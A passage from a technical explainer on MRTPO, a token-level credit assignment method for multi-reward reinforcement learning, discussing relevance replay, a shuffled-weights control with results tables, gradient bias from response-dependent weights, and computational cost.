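In one SQL response, the policy queried a table called `telefone`, which didn't exist. The reference query used `phone`. The replay placed most of the penalty on `telefone` and the selected columns, and most of the format credit on the tags.

The pattern is weaker when averaged over many responses. For the correctness reward, the selected columns received 10 percent of the total relevance, twice their share of the tokens. For the format reward, the tags also received about twice their share of the tokens. In tool calling, the correctness reward was assigned mostly to the reasoning that led to the call. Function names and punctuation, which appear in both right and wrong calls, received about a fifth of their share of the tokens.

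For each SQL reward, about 27 percent of the tokens held 80 percent of the relevance. With $\beta=0.5$, these tokens get an average weight of about 2, and the rest get about 0.6. The replay therefore indicates the position only roughly, while a text search would return it exactly.

### Shuffling the weights

MRTPO directs credit to particular tokens, but the uneven weights this produces might affect training by themselves, for instance by making some updates larger. To separate the two effects, Zhai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter SQL model with the same weights in random order within each response. The rewards stayed the same, but a weight of 2 that belonged to a wrong column might now fall on a comma.

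| Weights | Average SQL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct positions, separate weights for each reward | 73.15% |
| Correct positions, one set of weights for all rewards | 72.56% |
| Uniform (GDPO) | 71.55% |
| Shuffled | 71.03% |

Shuffling removed the whole gain and left the model slightly below GDPO. It scored lower than GDPO on five of the six tests.

A short calculation explains why this is a good control. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, and $\bar g$ the average over the response. For one reward whose weights average 1,

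$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,g_t=\bar g+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t-1)(g_t-\bar g).$$

The first term is the uniform update, and the second depends on which weight goes with which token. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version and points out that the second term averages to zero over random shuffles. A shuffled run therefore follows the uniform update plus noise. If uneven weights helped regardless of which tokens received them, the shuffled run should have kept some of the gain.

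The toy model of the forbidden phrase gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. Suppose that 27.5 percent of the 500 tokens share 80 percent of the relevance and that the deciding token is always among them. Putting the weights on the right tokens reduces the number of samples needed for signal to equal noise from 1,393 to about 500, while shuffling the weights raises it to about 1,900. The three cases rank in the same order as in the experiment.

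The 2.1-point gap between correct and shuffled positions is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points across ordinary runs of this model. The 0.5-point gap between shuffled and uniform weights could easily be chance. But Zhai and colleagues ran this test with only one model on one task, used three runs for each main result, and reported no spread for the shuffled runs. GDPO's runs varied six times as much on the smaller SQL model as on this one, so we can't assume the shuffled runs varied little.

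Other teams have run the same control on their own methods. Han and colleagues trained a model to solve problems with images, weighting each token by how closely it relates to the image. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's gradients to estimate which token updates would raise the reward. The last row repeats the result of Zhu and colleagues on medical and scientific questions.

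| Task | Model | Correct positions | Uniform | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 73.15 | 71.55 | 71.03 |
| Problems with images | Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.72 | 60.42 | 59.85 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval win rate) | Qwen3 14B | 49.57 | 37.39 | 32.62 |
| Medicine and science | Qwen3 8B | 64.5 | 60.3 | 53.1 |

Shuffled weights did worse than uniform ones every time, so uneven weights in the wrong places probably do some harm. The results also make it less likely that the SQL result was a fluke, and Hu and colleagues' model was twice the size of Zhai and colleagues' largest. The gains aren't comparable across rows because the methods and scores differ.

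Position matters less in some environments. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents that take many actions, dividing the reward first among actions and then among each action's tokens. Shuffling the token weights hurt performance in all three test environments. But in one of them, a simulated household, spreading each action's credit evenly across its tokens worked as well as the unshuffled weights. An action there may be only a few words long, which leaves little to gain from dividing the credit among them unevenly.

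### Does the update still follow the summed reward?

GDPO already departs from the gradient of the plain sum, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. MRTPO departs further, even though it preserves a response's total credit. In the five-token example, the total is zero under both methods, but only GDPO's update is zero. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same weighting formula and argues that weights averaging 1 preserve the scale of the update and only redistribute credit. Ma and colleagues make a narrower claim about their own weights, which also average 1. They say the weights preserve the average credit, "not the gradient direction or norm".

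Preserving the total also doesn't determine which tokens should get more credit. The method in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* preserves the total too, but gives the most sensitive tokens less credit.

A more serious problem is that tokens that don't affect the reward may no longer get an average push of zero. In the earlier derivation, the pushes cancelled because every possible next token had the same multiplier. They would still cancel if a token's weight depended only on the text before it. MRTPO comes close to this because it compares the policy's predictions at each position without using the token that followed. But its weights also depend on later tokens, because it divides by the average relevance of the whole response and the error message comes from the finished query.

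Suppose the policy has made a good start, so that its average advantage from this point is +0.8. It now chooses between two equally likely wordings that have no effect on the result. One tends to lead to more filler, which lowers the average relevance and raises the current token's weight to 1.5. With the other wording the weight is 1.1. The average push towards the first wording, measured on its log-odds, is

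$$0.5\times0.5\times0.8\times(1.5-1.1)=0.08,$$

whereas uniform weights would give zero. Training would slowly favour a wording that earns nothing.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, acknowledge this problem in a closely related method, which weights each token by the divergence between the policy's predictions with and without the rest of the response and its outcome. They write that because the weight depends on the sampled response, the baseline's contribution may not average to zero, so the method optimises a "weighted surrogate" instead of the expected reward. The method still trained about as well as GRPO overall, with one response per prompt instead of eight.

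MRTPO's weighted updates may not correspond to any surrogate objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) studies a common shortcut in reinforcement learning that leaves out a factor meant to shrink the updates at later steps. The resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and in one constructed example it drives the policy towards the worst possible outcome. The example shows that positive weights are not always safe, but it doesn't predict that MRTPO will fail, because MRTPO's weights depend on relevance instead of the time step.

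The smaller SQL model's responses were 40 percent shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO, which may be such a side effect. Zhai and colleagues attribute the shortening to giving reasoning that has no influence on the query less of the reward for a correct result. Under uniform weights, however, the average push on such reasoning is already zero, so reducing its share of the reward would not change that average. The changed update may have favoured short responses in some other way. Accuracy was at least as high with MRTPO, so the shortening did no visible harm here.

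*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out what these token weights should measure. It defines a token's forking value as the variance in the chance of success across the policy's possible next tokens. On average, the forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward. In the forbidden-phrase example, all of the 0.09 variance comes from token 250. Under an assumption about what later tokens reveal, the best weights are roughly proportional to the forking value.

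MRTPO's relevance is only a substitute for this. The two agree when the policy chooses a wrong column with some hesitation. But if the policy had already settled on `age` in its reasoning, writing `age` in the query would involve almost no choice, so the token's forking value would be close to zero. The reference query might still change the prediction there and give the token a high weight. The important choice would have come earlier, in the reasoning, which is where most of the correctness reward went in tool calling.

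### Cost and limits

Replaying a response takes one pass through the policy with all the information, plus one pass for each reward. MRTPO skips any reward that is the same for every response in a group, because its advantages are zero. In tool calling, the share of groups in which correctness varied fell from 61 percent in the first ten steps to about 10 percent. Across the experiments, MRTPO replayed 12 to 21 percent of the combinations of response and reward, and each training step took 10 to 20 percent longer than with GDPO.

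Faster learning can more than make up for the extra time per step. The 7-billion-parameter SQL model passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 steps, which take about as long as 66 to 72 GDPO steps. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps still spends the extra time, and in tool calling would gain little from it.

The method works only if the designer can write a check's information as text and that text changes the policy's predictions. A length reward does not meet these conditions, so Zhai and colleagues apply it equally to every token. A safety classifier that returns only a probability could also fall short, unless the designer can state the rule behind the score. Zhai and colleagues used only rewards that a program can check, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and left rewards from judge models to future work.
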